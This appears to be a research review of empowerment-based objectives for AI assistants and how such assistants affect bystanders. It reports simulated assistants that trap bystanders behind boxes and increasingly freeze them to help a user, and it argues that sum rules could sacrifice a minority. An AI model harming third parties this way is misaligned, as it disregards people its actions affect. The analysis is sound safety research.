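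Assistants also built bottlenecks, as in the hallway with the box. In the first version, an assistant that could only push helped the user less than one that could also pull, but harmed the bystander about as much. Restricting what the assistant could do, a common proposal for limiting side effects, therefore did not protect the bystander in this grid.

In other layouts, a bystander was trapped from the start and the assistant left them there. Whether this counts as disempowerment depends on the reference assistant used for comparison, because the trained assistant took nothing away from the bystander.

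Freezing a bystander is the most direct way to disempower them. In the first version's example, each freeze lasted four steps, and the assistant used it more and more as training went on, although nobody had rewarded it for freezing people. As freezing increased, the user's empowerment rose and the bystander's fell. A moving bystander can get in the user's way, so freezing them may leave the user with more places to go. The size of this benefit also depends on how the empowerment estimate models other people's movements.

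In these hand-made grids, the bystander's loss was statistically significant under all four objectives tested, which included measures of choice as well as empowerment. This is evidence that the result doesn't depend on one particular formula. However, the researchers acknowledge that each example is a single grid, chosen because it has the features that produce the effect.

### Why more capability did not always mean more harm

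Under goal inference, the rate of bystander disempowerment is highest in the condition with the most powerful action. Under empowerment, the two lowest rates occur with assistants that can move any box, so an assistant with more power over the environment does not always do more damage to the people it ignores.

Plausibly, an assistant with more ways to act can more often help the user without disempowering the bystander. If it can reach only the box in the hallway, it has to push that box to free the user, and the box may then block the bystander. An assistant that can move any box may be able to free the user by moving a different one. Yang and colleagues also mention, as a difference between the conditions, that the bodiless assistant cannot obstruct anyone by standing in a doorway.

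The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, because moving from adjacent boxes to any box both extends the assistant's reach and removes its body. A test would need an assistant with a body and long reach, or one with neither. Any explanation would also have to account for why the same change did not lower the rate under goal inference. Perhaps an assistant that knows which cell the user is heading for gains more from clearing the bystander out of the way, but the rates alone aren't enough to establish that.

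Under this hypothesis, extra capability helps the bystander only by accident, because the assistant has no preference for the harmless method and uses it when it is also the easiest for the user. The freezing action shows that new capabilities can include easy methods that are harmful.

### Less empowerment than with which assistant?

Every rate in the table depends on a comparison with an assistant that acts at random. Suppose a bystander is locked in a room and would have 2 bits of empowerment if the door were open. A random assistant hits the switch by chance and opens the door half the time, so the bystander has 1 bit on average. The trained assistant goes straight to the user and never touches the switch, so the bystander has 0. It has therefore disempowered the bystander by 1 bit per step compared with the random assistant. The loss would be zero compared with an assistant that does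 nothing, and 2 bits compared with one that always opens the door.

Using a random assistant as the reference can also hide harm. Suppose the door starts open and the random assistant closes it half the time by accident. A trained assistant that closes it half the time on purpose then has a disempowerment of zero, although the bystander would have had twice as many bits of empowerment if the assistant had stayed still. The reference can overstate or understate disempowerment depending on the layout, so there is no simple way to correct the rates.

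Researchers studying side effects have faced this problem before. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares three baselines for judging an agent's impact on the world. The first is the state in which the agent found the world. The second is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The third, called stepwise inaction, is updated at each step to the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

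When the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalised for changes it did not make. In the sushi restaurant example, a dish travels along a conveyor belt to a hungry customer. An agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, which would be an irreversible change. The same problem arises with a bystander's empowerment, which people change by moving around. On the empty 5×5 grid, going from the centre to a corner reduces the number of cells in reach from 21 to 10 and lowers empowerment by 1.07 bits. If a bystander went to sit in the corner, an assistant judged against the starting state would appear to have disempowered them.

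The other two baselines avoid this, but they treat repairs differently. Suppose the assistant blocks a hallway while the user passes and then clears it. Stepwise inaction penalizes the assistant when it blocks the hallway, and clearing the hallway later does not cancel the penalty. Yang and colleagues compare whole runs, so the bystander's recovery reduces the total loss. Their definition is closer to how people usually judge a temporary inconvenience, but it allows a later benefit to offset an earlier confinement.

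Doing nothing isn't always a neutral baseline, even if it seems a natural replacement for a random reference. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where inaction probably means a crash. Compared with a crash, almost any driving would seem to empower everyone nearby. They consider the design of safe baselines for such tasks an open problem. They also distinguish an agent that does nothing from one that was never there. This distinction matters for a robot assistant, which can block a hallway by standing still. A home without the robot may therefore be a fairer baseline for measuring its effect on a bystander.

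Theories of harm raise the same difficulty. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) defines harm relative to a default action, so an action can be harmful compared with one alternative and harmless compared with another. It offers no general method for choosing the default. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) instead uses a default level of utility, below which an outcome can count as harm. Applying this to bystanders would mean deciding that everyone is entitled to, say, 2 bits of empowerment, and asking whether the assistant caused someone to have less. The locked-in bystander would then be below that level whatever a random assistant might have done.

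The same work criticizes purely comparative accounts because they depend only on whether the outcome would have been different without the action. Suppose the assistant pushes a box into a hallway that the user was about to block with a chair. The bystander would have been trapped either way, so a comparison of runs assigns the assistant no disempowerment, even though the assistant closed the hallway. D measures the difference an assistant makes, and it can't be used to determine who is responsible for the bystander's situation.

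### Fixed people and short horizons

The simulated people can't respond to the assistant the way real people would. A bystander who finds a box in the hallway can't ask the assistant to move it, complain to the user, or learn to leave earlier. The user can't notice that their robot has trapped somebody and tell it to stop. These omissions probably make the harm look more persistent than it would be in a household whose members talk to each other. They matter less when the bystander is a stranger who can't reach the user.

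Part of the bystander's measured loss may come from unfamiliarity with the assistant being tested. In the first version, the researchers trained the simulated people alongside an assistant that moved at random, so that they would meet many different situations without getting used to a helpful or hostile partner. If the reference assistant also moves at random, the bystander has practised with it but never with the assistant being tested. A few more rounds of training with the tested assistant could remove this part of the loss, so letting the people keep learning would test the explanation.

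Because the horizon is only three steps, D, like the choice measures, misses the loss of a distant area that the bystander never approaches during the run. Even on a 5×5 grid, opposite corners are eight steps apart. A short horizon can also exaggerate a brief obstruction. If a person has to wait three steps for a doorway to clear, they lose every option beyond it on a three-step measure, but on a ten-step measure they still have seven steps to use it.

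All of these experiments concern movement through space, but the language-model assistants now in use can reduce people's control in other ways. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants designed for one user, describes people sharing an account who delete their histories or omit sensitive details because someone else might read them. When a family shares an assistant, parents can inspect a child's conversations and require permission for new ones, which reduces the child's control over those conversations. The review also covers agents that spread false claims about another person after someone impersonates the user. These cases are evidence that single-user assistants affect other people outside simulations. They don't show how often an assistant trained to maximize empowerment would have such effects, and an empowerment score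 could detect the effects only if its designer had included privacy and reputation among the features of the state.

Yang and colleagues tried an objective that adds the bystander's empowerment to the user's, which greatly reduced the bystander's losses but left the user with less reward. To use this objective, the assistant has to estimate both people's empowerment, and each estimate depends on what the assistant assumes the other person will do.

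## How other people's behaviour enters each person's empowerment

Suppose Ana and Ben live together and share one car. Each morning, either of them can stay at home or drive to the office, the beach or the shops, but they never travel together. If Ben stays at home, Ana can be in any of four places, so she has 2 bits of empowerment. Likewise, Ben has 2 bits if Ana stays at home. An assistant that adds these numbers gets 4 bits, or an option count of 16. But Ana and Ben can bring about only seven outcomes (both stay at home, Ana takes the car to one of three places, or Ben does), which is 2.81 bits.

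The sum is too high because it counts the car twice. Ana and Ben each have 2 bits only if the other leaves them the car.

This error can lead the assistant to make bad choices. A second car would raise the number of outcomes from 7 to 16, but the sum is already 4 bits, so the assistant gains nothing by providing one. If it could instead replace the car with two bicycles, each good for two of the three destinations, Ana and Ben would each have three options whatever the other did. Together they would have nine outcomes, or 3.17 bits, but the assistant would keep the car because the sum for the car is 4 bits. It would make the same mistake with a bathroom, a meeting room or anything else that only one person can use at a time.

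### What the assistant assumes about the other person

The calculation above treats the other person as passive. Each simulated agent in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* makes the same assumption, picking the action that leads to its highest empowerment at the next step if all the others do nothing. This requires no knowledge of anyone's habits, but it works well only for people who rarely get in each other's way.

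Yang and colleagues let the others act at random instead. Their estimator, which they use for both the user and the bystander, works as follows:

1. Give the person one of their available actions, draw a random action for everyone else, and simulate the result.
2. For the remaining steps of the three-step horizon, let everyone move at random, including the person.
3. Record the person's final position and nothing else.
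4. Repeat this many times for each action, to estimate the probability P(x | a) that the person ends at position x after starting with action a.
5. Average these probabilities over all k actions to get P(x), and compute

E = (1/k) Σₐ Σₓ P(x | a) log₂ [P(x | a) / P(x)].

The result is the mutual information between the person's first action and their final position, when all first actions are equally likely. It can be much smaller than three-step empowerment. On Klyubin and colleagues' open grid, a person can reach 25 cells in three steps, so their three-step empowerment is 4.64 bits. The estimator gives 0.71 bits, because the two random steps that follow the first action weaken its effect on the final position. The estimator's values can still show which of two states leaves a person more control, but they don't measure how many options the person has.

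The estimator also differs from the paper's formal definition in that it makes the simulated people act at random, so it can count options they never use when pursuing their goals. The definition gives no credit for these options because it uses the goal-directed policies that the simulated people follow.

If Ben chooses each of his four options equally often, he wants the car on three mornings out of four. Suppose they toss a coin when both want it. Ana then gets the car on 5 out of 8 of the mornings when she wants it, and her empowerment falls from 2 bits to 1.03. Their combined empowerment is 2.06 bits, and a second car would now increase the assistant's objective.

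Yang and colleagues suggest that the random model also reduced the incentive to freeze bystanders, since a bystander who moves randomly in the simulation will often get out of the user's way without being frozen. They didn't rerun the experiment with a different model of the bystander to test this explanation.

A more realistic approach is to use what the assistant knows about people's habits. If Ben drives to the office at seven every morning, before Ana is up, she has 0 bits. If Ana always stays at home, Ben has 2 bits. However, this approach can still double count. If both usually stay at home, each has 2 bits given the other's habit, and the sum is 4 again. A habit can also make someone look powerless when they could ask for the car.

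Heitzig and Potham average over the goals that the other people might have. Their assistant models how Ben would behave for each possible goal and computes Ana's chance of attaining each of her own goals across all these cases, without guessing where Ben wants to go. If Ben is equally likely to want any of the four places, Ana again gets the car 5 times out of 8. Their measure gives more weight to goals that a person can attain reliably. With their preferred setting and no discount for delay, it gives Ana 1.12 bits.

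This model and the random one predict the same behaviour from Ben on a single morning, but they differ over longer periods. Someone who moves at random for ten steps tends to stay near where they started, while someone with a goal may cross the room and block a doorway on the far side.

### What people expect of each other

Ana's chances also depend on what she thinks Ben will do. Heitzig and Potham (2025) separate two calculations in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier version of their proposal. The first predicts Ana's actions from her fixed beliefs about other people, which may be wrong. The second uses the assistant's best prediction of everyone's behaviour to compute how likely those actions are to succeed.

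Suppose Ana wrongly believes that Ben needs the car today, so she doesn't try to take it. Her channel capacity is still 2 bits, because capacity depends on the best way she could act, but her goal-attainment power is low, because she won't use the car. An assistant whose objective is goal-attainment power could help her just by telling her that the car is free.

The 2025 version also models people as cautious, in that they choose actions assuming the assistant will make the worst move its commitments allow. Heitzig and Potham say this assumption is meant to give the assistant a reason to make commitments, and isn't meant to be realistic. The later version leaves the behaviour model more open. People can adapt to the assistant's past actions, but they don't play a best response to its policy because they can't observe it.

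Game theorists would normally look for an equilibrium, in which everyone's behaviour is a best response to everyone else's. The 2025 version avoids this, partly because there may be more than one equilibrium. If Ana and Ben dislike walking to the garage for nothing, each should stay in when the other is going to take the car. There are then two equilibria, one in which Ana takes the car and one in which Ben does, and they give the two people very different amounts of power.

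### Several senders on one channel

Information theorists have long studied a similar problem in communication, where several senders share a line. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2012), in *Perception-action loops of multiple agents*, applied this work to agents that share an environment. In their model, two agents choose actions A and B at the same time, and together these determine the next state S. This is a multiple-access channel, which has two senders and one receiver. If the agents choose independently, the information rates r_A and r_B that they can achieve must satisfy

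r_A ≤ I(A; S | B), r_B ≤ I(B; S | A), r_A + r_B ≤ I(A, B; S).

Here I(A; S | B) is the information that the state carries about A for an observer who already knows B. Ana and Ben can each reach 2 bits if the other stays at home, so each passive number is correct by itself. The third inequality limits the sum. If they choose independently and toss a coin when both want the car, their actions can jointly carry at most 2.5 bits.

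With coordination, they can reach 2.81 bits, because they can agree on any of the seven outcomes and never need the coin. Capdepuy and colleagues call the independent maximum the total capacity and the coordinated maximum the joint capacity. They use these to separate three kinds of interference:

- **None.** Each agent controls a separate part of the world, such as the light in their own room. Coordination adds nothing.
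- **Weak.** The agents limit each other, but coordination doesn't raise the total. A staircase light with a switch on each floor is an example. Ana has 1 bit if Ben leaves his switch alone, and the same is true of Ben. Together they still have only 1 bit, because the light is either on or off. If Ben flips his switch half the time at random, Ana has no control at all.
- **Strong.** Coordination raises the total. Suppose two people carry a sofa and each pulls left or right, with chance deciding the direction when they disagree. They can jointly control at most 0.5 bits if they choose independently, and 1 bit if they agree first.

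In the staircase light example, the sum of the two people's empowerment depends on how the other person is modelled. The sum is 2 bits under the passive model and 0 under the random model, while the pair's joint empowerment is 1 bit.

The passive model can also make the sum too low. Capdepuy and colleagues placed two agents side by side in a corridor, where each could step left, step right or stay. If the other agent never moves, each can only step away or stay, so each has 1 bit of empowerment and the sum is 2 bits. But if one steps away, the other can follow. The pair can therefore reach six arrangements, which gives 2.58 bits with coordination and 2.5 bits without it. When two or more empty tiles separate the agents, they can't collide in one step, and the total is 3.17 bits with or without coordination.

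They also sampled abstract channels with two actions per agent and four possible outcomes. Coordination never more than doubled the capacity. This is a numerical pattern, not a proof. The whole analysis covers only two agents, one step, and a fixed starting state that both can observe.

Agents need a common source of information to coordinate, such as a calendar that tells Ana and Ben who has the car and where to go. Capdepuy and colleagues prove that, in their model, coordination adds no capacity once an observer knows what the common source contained. Someone who had read the calendar could learn no more from Ana and Ben's movements than was possible without coordination. If the assistant writes the calendar, Ana and Ben's measured joint capacity would therefore include control that partly belongs to the assistant.

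Over several steps, people also react to each other, which is another reason their control can be overestimated. Suppose Ana goes out only after she sees Ben bring the car back. Her action reveals where the car is, although she didn't put it there, and ordinary mutual information could count this as her influence. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) describes Capdepuy's extension of empowerment, which replaces mutual information with directed information. Directed information measures how actions influence later observations and excludes how observations influence later actions.

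### Treating other people's actions as noise

In the multiple-access channel, both agents send to the same receiver. If Ana cares only about where she ends up and Ben only about where he does, each needs a separate receiver. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* therefore uses an interference channel, in which other agents' actions reach each receiver as noise.

This makes the calculation circular. Ana's empowerment depends on how Ben acts, and the way of acting that gives Ben the most control depends on how Ana acts. The paper solves this by finding the distribution of actions that gives one agent the most control while everyone else's distribution is held fixed, then doing the same for each agent in turn until the distributions stop changing. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can increase its own empowerment by changing only its own distribution.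 As in the single-agent definition, these distributions are used to measure empowerment, not to predict what anyone will do. To make the calculation tractable, the paper assumes small actions, Gaussian noise and a limit on each agent's effort.

The same idea applied to the car gives Ana and Ben 0.96 bits each. The table compares the models.

| Assumption about the other person | Ana | Ben | Sum |
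|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stays at home | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Chooses at random | 1.03 | 1.03 | 2.06 |
| Follows a habit (Ben drives at seven, Ana stays in) | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Pursues any of four goals (goal-attainment power) | 1.12 | 1.12 | 2.24 |
| Equilibrium | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.92 |
| Coordinates, with the pair counted as one agent | – | – | 2.81 |

When empowerment is measured as mutual information, double counting is impossible if Ana and Ben act independently and each acts the same way in both calculations. The equilibrium meets this condition, but the passive model violates it by treating each person as active in their own calculation and idle in the other's.

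A sum that avoids double counting can still lead the assistant to a poor choice. Suppose each bicycle reaches only one destination, so Ana and Ben have two options each, or 2 bits in total. An assistant that uses the equilibrium values would replace the car with the bicycles, because the car's total is only 1.92 bits. Yet Ana and Ben can bring about only four outcomes with the bicycles, compared with seven with the car if they talk to each other.

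The paper's simulations show how strongly one agent's behaviour can affect another's empowerment. In one, an elastic tendon joins two pendulums, each with its own motor. When one motor was much stronger and both agents maximized their own empowerment, the stronger pendulum tended to reach the upright position and hold the weaker one back. When the right-hand agent instead maximized the left-hand agent's empowerment, the left pendulum could reach the upright position with a motor too weak to do so alone. In another simulation, of a flock of 100, all the others maximized one leader's empowerment. They aligned with each other while the leader moved against them, so the leader gained control over its direction and the others gave up some control over their own.

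### The power of a group

Joint capacity treats a group as a single agent that controls every member's actions. It can be higher or lower than the sum of the members' empowerment, as in the staircase light example, and it can change when no individual's empowerment does. Suppose the assistant disconnects the phone that Ana and Ben use to agree on the car. Under the random model, neither person's empowerment changes, because that model never included an agreement, but the pair's joint capacity falls from 2.81 bits to 2.5.

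In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham mention a way to include such losses. An assistant could define a group's collective power as its ability to attain collective goals, then base the aggregate on the power of every group and every individual. This would give it a reason to protect people's ability to organize, but the number of groups grows very quickly with the number of people. Ten people form 1,023 groups, counting individuals, and thirty form more than a billion. Collective power also requires an assumption about how well the members cooperate. For example, Ana and Ben can't reach their joint capacity of 2.81 bits in practice if they aren't on speaking terms.

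### What the assistant has to know

To compute any of these numbers, the assistant needs a world model that predicts the results of people's actions. It also needs to know which actions each person can take and how the others are likely to behave. Of the three, the world model is the easiest to reuse with strangers, because a door or a car works much the same way for everyone.

A model of behaviour is harder to obtain, but the assistant may not need one for each individual. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive people's possible goals from language models, which learn from statistical data about human goals, and they expect to base part of the behaviour model on social norms. This could work for typical behaviour at a railway station but fail for a person who behaves unusually.

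The assistant may also be able to ignore most people. In the simulated flock, the average influence between agents in the nearest distance band was more than 700 times that in the next. But people can share resources over long distances. If Ben takes the car, he limits Ana's options even when he is 50 kilometres away.

The least realistic requirement for estimating a stranger's empowerment is knowing which actions they can take. In a gridworld, everyone has the same few moves, and the designer knows them all. Yang and colleagues say that adding several bystanders to the objective requires potentially unrealistic assumptions about how well the assistant knows each one's action space. A stranger in a corridor may have a key to the side door, or may be unable to lift the box that blocks the main one, and the assistant may learn neither fact by watching them for a few minutes. If it doesn't know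 about the key, it may give up a useful action to keep the corridor clear for someone who has another way out. If it wrongly assumes that the stranger can move the box, it may leave them trapped and still estimate their empowerment as high.

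## Sums, weighted sums and products of empowerment

An assistant that has an empowerment value for each person still needs one score to maximize, and the simplest way to get one is to add the values up. With E₁, …, Eₙ in bits, the sum rule is

E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ.

A weighted sum, w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₙEₙ, lets some people count for more than others. A product rule multiplies the values instead, so one small value pulls down the whole product. Whether this makes the rule fairer to people with little empowerment depends on whether the assistant multiplies bits or option counts.

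### Bits or option counts

Person i's option count is kᵢ = 2^Eᵢ, so

k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ = 2^(E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ).

The right-hand side increases with the sum of bits, so adding bits ranks outcomes in the same order as multiplying option counts. Adding option counts can give a different order, and so can multiplying bits.

Suppose an assistant controls the locks in a building where three people work. Any number of people can be in a room at once, so nobody's options depend on where the others go. Plan A gives each person access to 4 rooms. Plan B gives two people access to 16 rooms each and confines the third to 1 room. Plan C gives each person access to 5 rooms.

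| Plan | Option counts | Sum of option counts | Sum of bits | Product of option counts | Product of bits |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 6 | 64 | 8 |
| B | 16, 16, 1 | 33 | 8 | 256 | 0 |
| C | 5, 5, 5 | 15 | 7.0 | 125 | 12.5 |

Plan B has the highest sum of option counts and the highest sum of bits, although it leaves the third person with a single outcome. Plan B has the lowest product of bits, and plan C has the highest.

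The two sums agree on these plans but can disagree on others. Suppose plan D opens 30 rooms to one person and confines the other two. Its option counts add up to 32, more than twice as many as plan C's, but it has only 4.9 bits, fewer than plan A. An assistant that adds option counts values an extra room equally whoever gets it, while one that adds bits does the same for a doubling of someone's options.

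Adding bits therefore includes some concern for people with few options. If two people divide 20 rooms between them, 10 each gives a total of 6.6 bits, while a split of 16 and 4 gives 6. This concern is limited because an option count is never below one, so its logarithm is never below 0, and the most anyone can lose is the bits they started with. When economists add up logarithms of income, by contrast, the logarithm falls without limit as someone's income approaches zero, so no gain to others makes up for leaving that person with nothing.

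### How a sum sacrifices a minority

Each person's possible loss is finite, so enough small gains can always outweigh it. Suppose an action gives 99 people 0.1 bits each and takes 9 bits from one person. The gains add up to 9.9 bits, so the assistant takes the action. A gain of 0.1 bits is about 7% more options, such as 15 rooms instead of 14. A loss of 9 bits takes someone from 512 options to one. If a million people gained, 0.00001 bits each would be enough, and none of them would notice it. This follows from the formula alone, though an experiment could show how often such choices come up.

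Adding option counts can make the problem better or worse. If 99 people each go from 14 rooms to 15 (about 0.1 bits), they gain 99 options in total while the one person loses 511, so the assistant leaves that person alone. If the 99 start with 100 rooms each and again gain 0.1 bits, they gain about 710 options in total, so the assistant goes ahead despite the one person's loss.

A sum also favours whoever gains the most bits from a given amount of help. Suppose two people are each boxed in on an open grid, and the assistant has time to free only one of them. The faster person can take five steps within the horizon and would gain 5.93 bits. The slower person can take two steps and would gain 3.70 bits, so the assistant frees the faster one. A commenter on *Freedom Is All We Need*, a forum post that proposes maximizing the sum of how free everyone feels, asked whether someone whose freedom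 takes far fewer resources to provide than a neighbour's should get more of it. Maximizing a sum gives that person more whenever resources are limited.

### The case for adding

Adding up people's empowerment has advantages that a fairer rule may have to give up. Every gain counts, however small and whoever receives it. One person's trivial loss can't stop the assistant from doing something that helps everyone else a great deal, so an assistant that maximizes a sum will rarely do nothing.

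Sums are also easy to break into parts. When the assistant compares two actions, it can ignore everyone whom neither action affects, because their empowerment is the same either way. A kitchen robot, for example, doesn't need to estimate the empowerment of people across town. Everyone's total empowerment over a week is likewise the sum of each person's weekly total, so engineers can estimate each person's total separately.

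A product of bits doesn't split up this way. Suppose Ana and Ben take turns using something over two days, so that each has 4 bits on one day and none on the other. If the assistant multiplies their bits each day, it gets 0 on both days. If it multiplies their two-day totals, it gets 16. The assistant therefore rates taking turns as worthless or good depending on when it multiplies. An assistant that adds gets 8 bits in either case.

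When people don't interfere with each other, two to the power of their summed bits is the number of combined outcomes the group can bring about, which is 256 under plan B. If people share something, such as a car, the sum may count it twice.

### Products and people with zero bits

Multiplying bits heavily penalizes taking away someone's last options. If the third person in the building kept 0.01 bits, the other two would each need more than 28 bits, or over 300 million options, to match plan A's score. If the third person kept 0 bits, no gain to the others would be enough.

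But this protection fails once someone's empowerment is already zero, because the product is then zero whatever happens to everyone else. Plan B scores 0, and so does a plan that confines all three people, or one that confines the third and opens a thousand rooms to the other two. A person who is asleep has no options for the next few steps, so one sleeper could leave the assistant with no reason to prefer any plan to another, since no action, useful or harmful, would change the score.

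A designer could leave anyone with zero bits out of the product, but an AI could then raise the score by reducing a person with less than one bit to zero. For example, reducing someone from 0.5 bits to zero would remove a factor of a half and double the score. *Freedom Is All We Need* describes a similar problem with averages, where an AI might have no incentive to cure a sick person with a low freedom score because that person's death would raise the average.

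Another repair is to add 1 bit to everyone's value before multiplying. Plan B then scores 25, compared with 27 for plan A and 37 for plan C, so confining the third person lowers the score much less than before. Since 1 bit is the control of one lamp, this change has the same effect as giving everyone a lamp and counting it as part of the state. With four lamps each, plan B scores 256, plan C 253 and plan A 216. The product rule now ranks plan B first, even though the third person is still confined to one room and has gained only a choice of 16 lamp settings. The protection the rule gives the third person therefore depends on what the modeller counts as an outcome. A sum of bits ranks the plans in the same order with or without the lamps, because the lamps add the same 4 bits per person to every plan.

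A product works better than a sum when one person's empowerment is measured on the wrong scale. If the assistant's estimator doubles Ana's empowerment in every outcome, all the products double and the ranking of outcomes stays the same. In a sum, the same error doubles Ana's weight relative to everyone else's.

A large group can also outweigh one person under a product, provided that nobody's empowerment reaches zero. If 99 people each go from 5 bits to 5.1, the product is multiplied by 7.1. The assistant would accept this gain even if it cut the hundredth person from 9 bits to 1.3, or from 512 options to between two and three.

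### An experiment with a user and a bystander

Yang and colleagues tested whether the sum rule prevents bystander disempowerment. In their first version, they predicted that simply adding the bystander's empowerment would not fully solve the problem. Their joint-empowerment assistant maximizes V_U + V_B, the equally weighted sum of the user's and the bystander's expected empowerment over the run.

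The tests used 110 key-and-goal layouts, in which each simulated person has to pick up a key before entering a goal for a reward. The user-only assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In those 106, the joint assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the other 48%. Across all 106, the user received significantly less reward with the joint assistant than with the user-only assistant, and the bystander significantly more.

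The appendix reports "no significant difference" without specifying the comparison, so it is unclear how well the sum worked. If the researchers compared the end of the assistant's training with the start, as in the first version, the bystander in those 48% of layouts kept about as much empowerment as before, and the sum prevented the loss. If they compared the joint assistant with the user-only assistant, the bystander was still disempowered in nearly half of the layouts. The first version calls joint empowerment "very effective" at preventing disempowerment, which better fits a comparison with the start of training.

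The user's loss is surprising, because in the hallway grid the assistant could have freed the user without trapping the bystander. But an assistant that maximizes the sum should still give up 1 bit of the user's empowerment if that would add 2 bits to the bystander's. Training may also have found a worse policy because the assistant had two people to learn about. The reported averages don't distinguish between these explanations. In the one layout that Yang and colleagues illustrate, the user had less empowerment and reward than with the user-only assistant, but both people did better than with an assistant that acted at random.

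The researchers suggest that an assistant which accepts a lower reward for its user to preserve a bystander's agency may be better aligned with the values of society as a whole. The experiment can't settle this, because the answer depends on whose interests the assistant should serve. It also included only one bystander, so it can't show whether an assistant maximizing a sum of empowerment would sacrifice a few people for many.

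### Empowerment of a group

Yang and colleagues credit the sum to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020). But van der Heiden and colleagues instead define joint empowerment as the channel capacity from all the agents' actions together to the next state, which they describe as the group's collective empowerment "if seen as a single organism". For the shared staircase light, this capacity is 1 bit, while the sum of the two people's empowerment can be 2 bits.

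To train an agent to respond to its partners, the researchers do add up the transfer empowerment from each partner to that agent. Transfer empowerment is the capacity from one agent's action to another agent's next action, and it is high when the second agent would respond reliably to whatever the first one did. Doing this for every agent means estimating a value for each ordered pair, which is 90 values for ten agents. The researchers therefore offer joint empowerment as a substitute that takes less computation.

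They add these measures to a task reward that all the agents share. In one task, three agents had to reach three different landmarks without colliding. A standard training method had a collision rate of 53.3% and a success rate of 80.5%. With joint empowerment as a bonus, the collision rate fell to 13.3% and the success rate rose to 95.9%. According to the researchers, joint empowerment is low when agents have little room to manoeuvre, so the bonus taught them to keep out of each other's way.

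This is good evidence that the bonus helps a team of AI agents with a shared aim. It is much weaker evidence about an assistant that serves people with separate aims, because a team has no reason to care which member has control. Transfer empowerment would be an especially strange objective for an assistant, since it could reward making one person's behaviour depend more closely on another's.

Researchers had already combined the empowerment of different agents in video games. In 2016, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton proposed coupled empowerment maximization for computer-controlled companions. According to *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018), the companion maximizes its own empowerment and has two additional drives, one of which is to maximize the player's empowerment. This drive motivates it to protect and help the player. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*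 (2018) applied coupled empowerment minimization to adversaries. In a weighted sum, such an adversary corresponds to a negative weight on the player's empowerment.

A game companion that can't stay alive is of little use to the player, so it makes sense to count the companion's own empowerment. In an assistance objective, the same term lets gains in the assistant's empowerment offset losses in people's. Suppose a robot gains 3 bits of empowerment by standing in a central doorway, where it traps a person and reduces their empowerment from 2 bits to 0. An unweighted sum that includes the robot rises by 1 bit.

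### Pedestrians in a crowd

A robot that moves through a crowd affects many people briefly, and none of them may be its user. Van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020), in *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot to reach a goal among five simulated pedestrians. Its reward at each step is

(1 − β) × pedestrians' empowerment + β × task reward,

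with β = 0.25. The task reward is for reaching the goal without collisions or uncomfortably close passes. The pedestrians don't have separate weights. The robot computes their empowerment from maps of the space around each person, joined into a single state, so the formula has no explicit rule for combining people.

With the empowerment robot, the pedestrians took 9.1 seconds on average to reach their destinations, as fast as when they couldn't see the robot and so made no effort to avoid it. With a competing robot that had learned without an empowerment reward, they took 10.7 seconds. The empowerment robot itself needed 10.9 seconds, compared with 10.6 for its competitor. It therefore saved each pedestrian 1.6 seconds on average but took 0.3 seconds longer itself. In a separate study, 30 people each controlled one pedestrian in a simulator, and they rated the empowerment robot as more social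 than the alternatives.

These results support counting everyone's empowerment when small concessions by the robot can help several people. But the average travel time doesn't show whether all five pedestrians benefited. If four of them saved 3 seconds each and the fifth lost 4, the average saving would still be 1.6 seconds.

Baddam, Chalaki and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of a Lost Metric*, use empowerment to evaluate robots trained in other ways. They estimate each pedestrian's empowerment at every step until that person arrives, average it over the journey, and then average the results over all pedestrians with equal weights. For a fixed number of people, an average ranks outcomes in the same order as a sum, so it also ignores how empowerment is distributed among them. For example, four pedestrians with 3 bits each and one with none have the same average as five with 2.4 bits each.

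If the researchers added up each person's empowerment over time, a pedestrian who took twice as long to arrive could have twice the total, and a robot could raise the score by delaying people. Averaging over each journey first avoids this problem, but the average may leave out part of the journey if a collision ends the run early. This matters in these simulations because people start around a circle and cross to the opposite side, and their empowerment falls as they meet in the middle and recovers afterwards.

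Baddam and colleagues compared four navigation methods over 500 trials each. Success rates ranged from 5% to 99%, and the researchers note that a method with a low success rate can still have high mean empowerment. They treat the two as separate measures of performance, which is reasonable for an evaluation. They also suggest that empowerment metrics could guide the design of robot behaviour, but a robot trained to maximize mean empowerment alone might learn that a collision improves its score.

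### Who sets the weights?

The robot's β might look like a moral judgement that pedestrians matter three times as much as the task. It isn't, because empowerment and task reward are on different scales, and the researchers chose the value that gave the best results on their measures of success and distance. When both quantities are in bits and belong to people, a weight is easier to interpret. With one user and one bystander, the assistant maximizes

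V_U + λV_B,

where λ is the value of one bit for the bystander, measured in bits for the user. With λ = 0, the bystander is ignored, and λ = 1 gives the equal weights that Yang and colleagues used. With λ = 0.25, the assistant will take 3 bits from the bystander to give the user 1 bit, but with λ = 0.5 it won't.

Even a very small λ can prevent needless harm. If two actions help the user equally and one of them traps the bystander, any positive weight makes the assistant choose the other. Similarly, in Alamdari and colleagues' experiment, a caring coefficient just above 0.011 was enough to make the first agent return the key. Testing several values of λ could show how much of the bystander's loss the assistant can avoid before the user has to give anything up.

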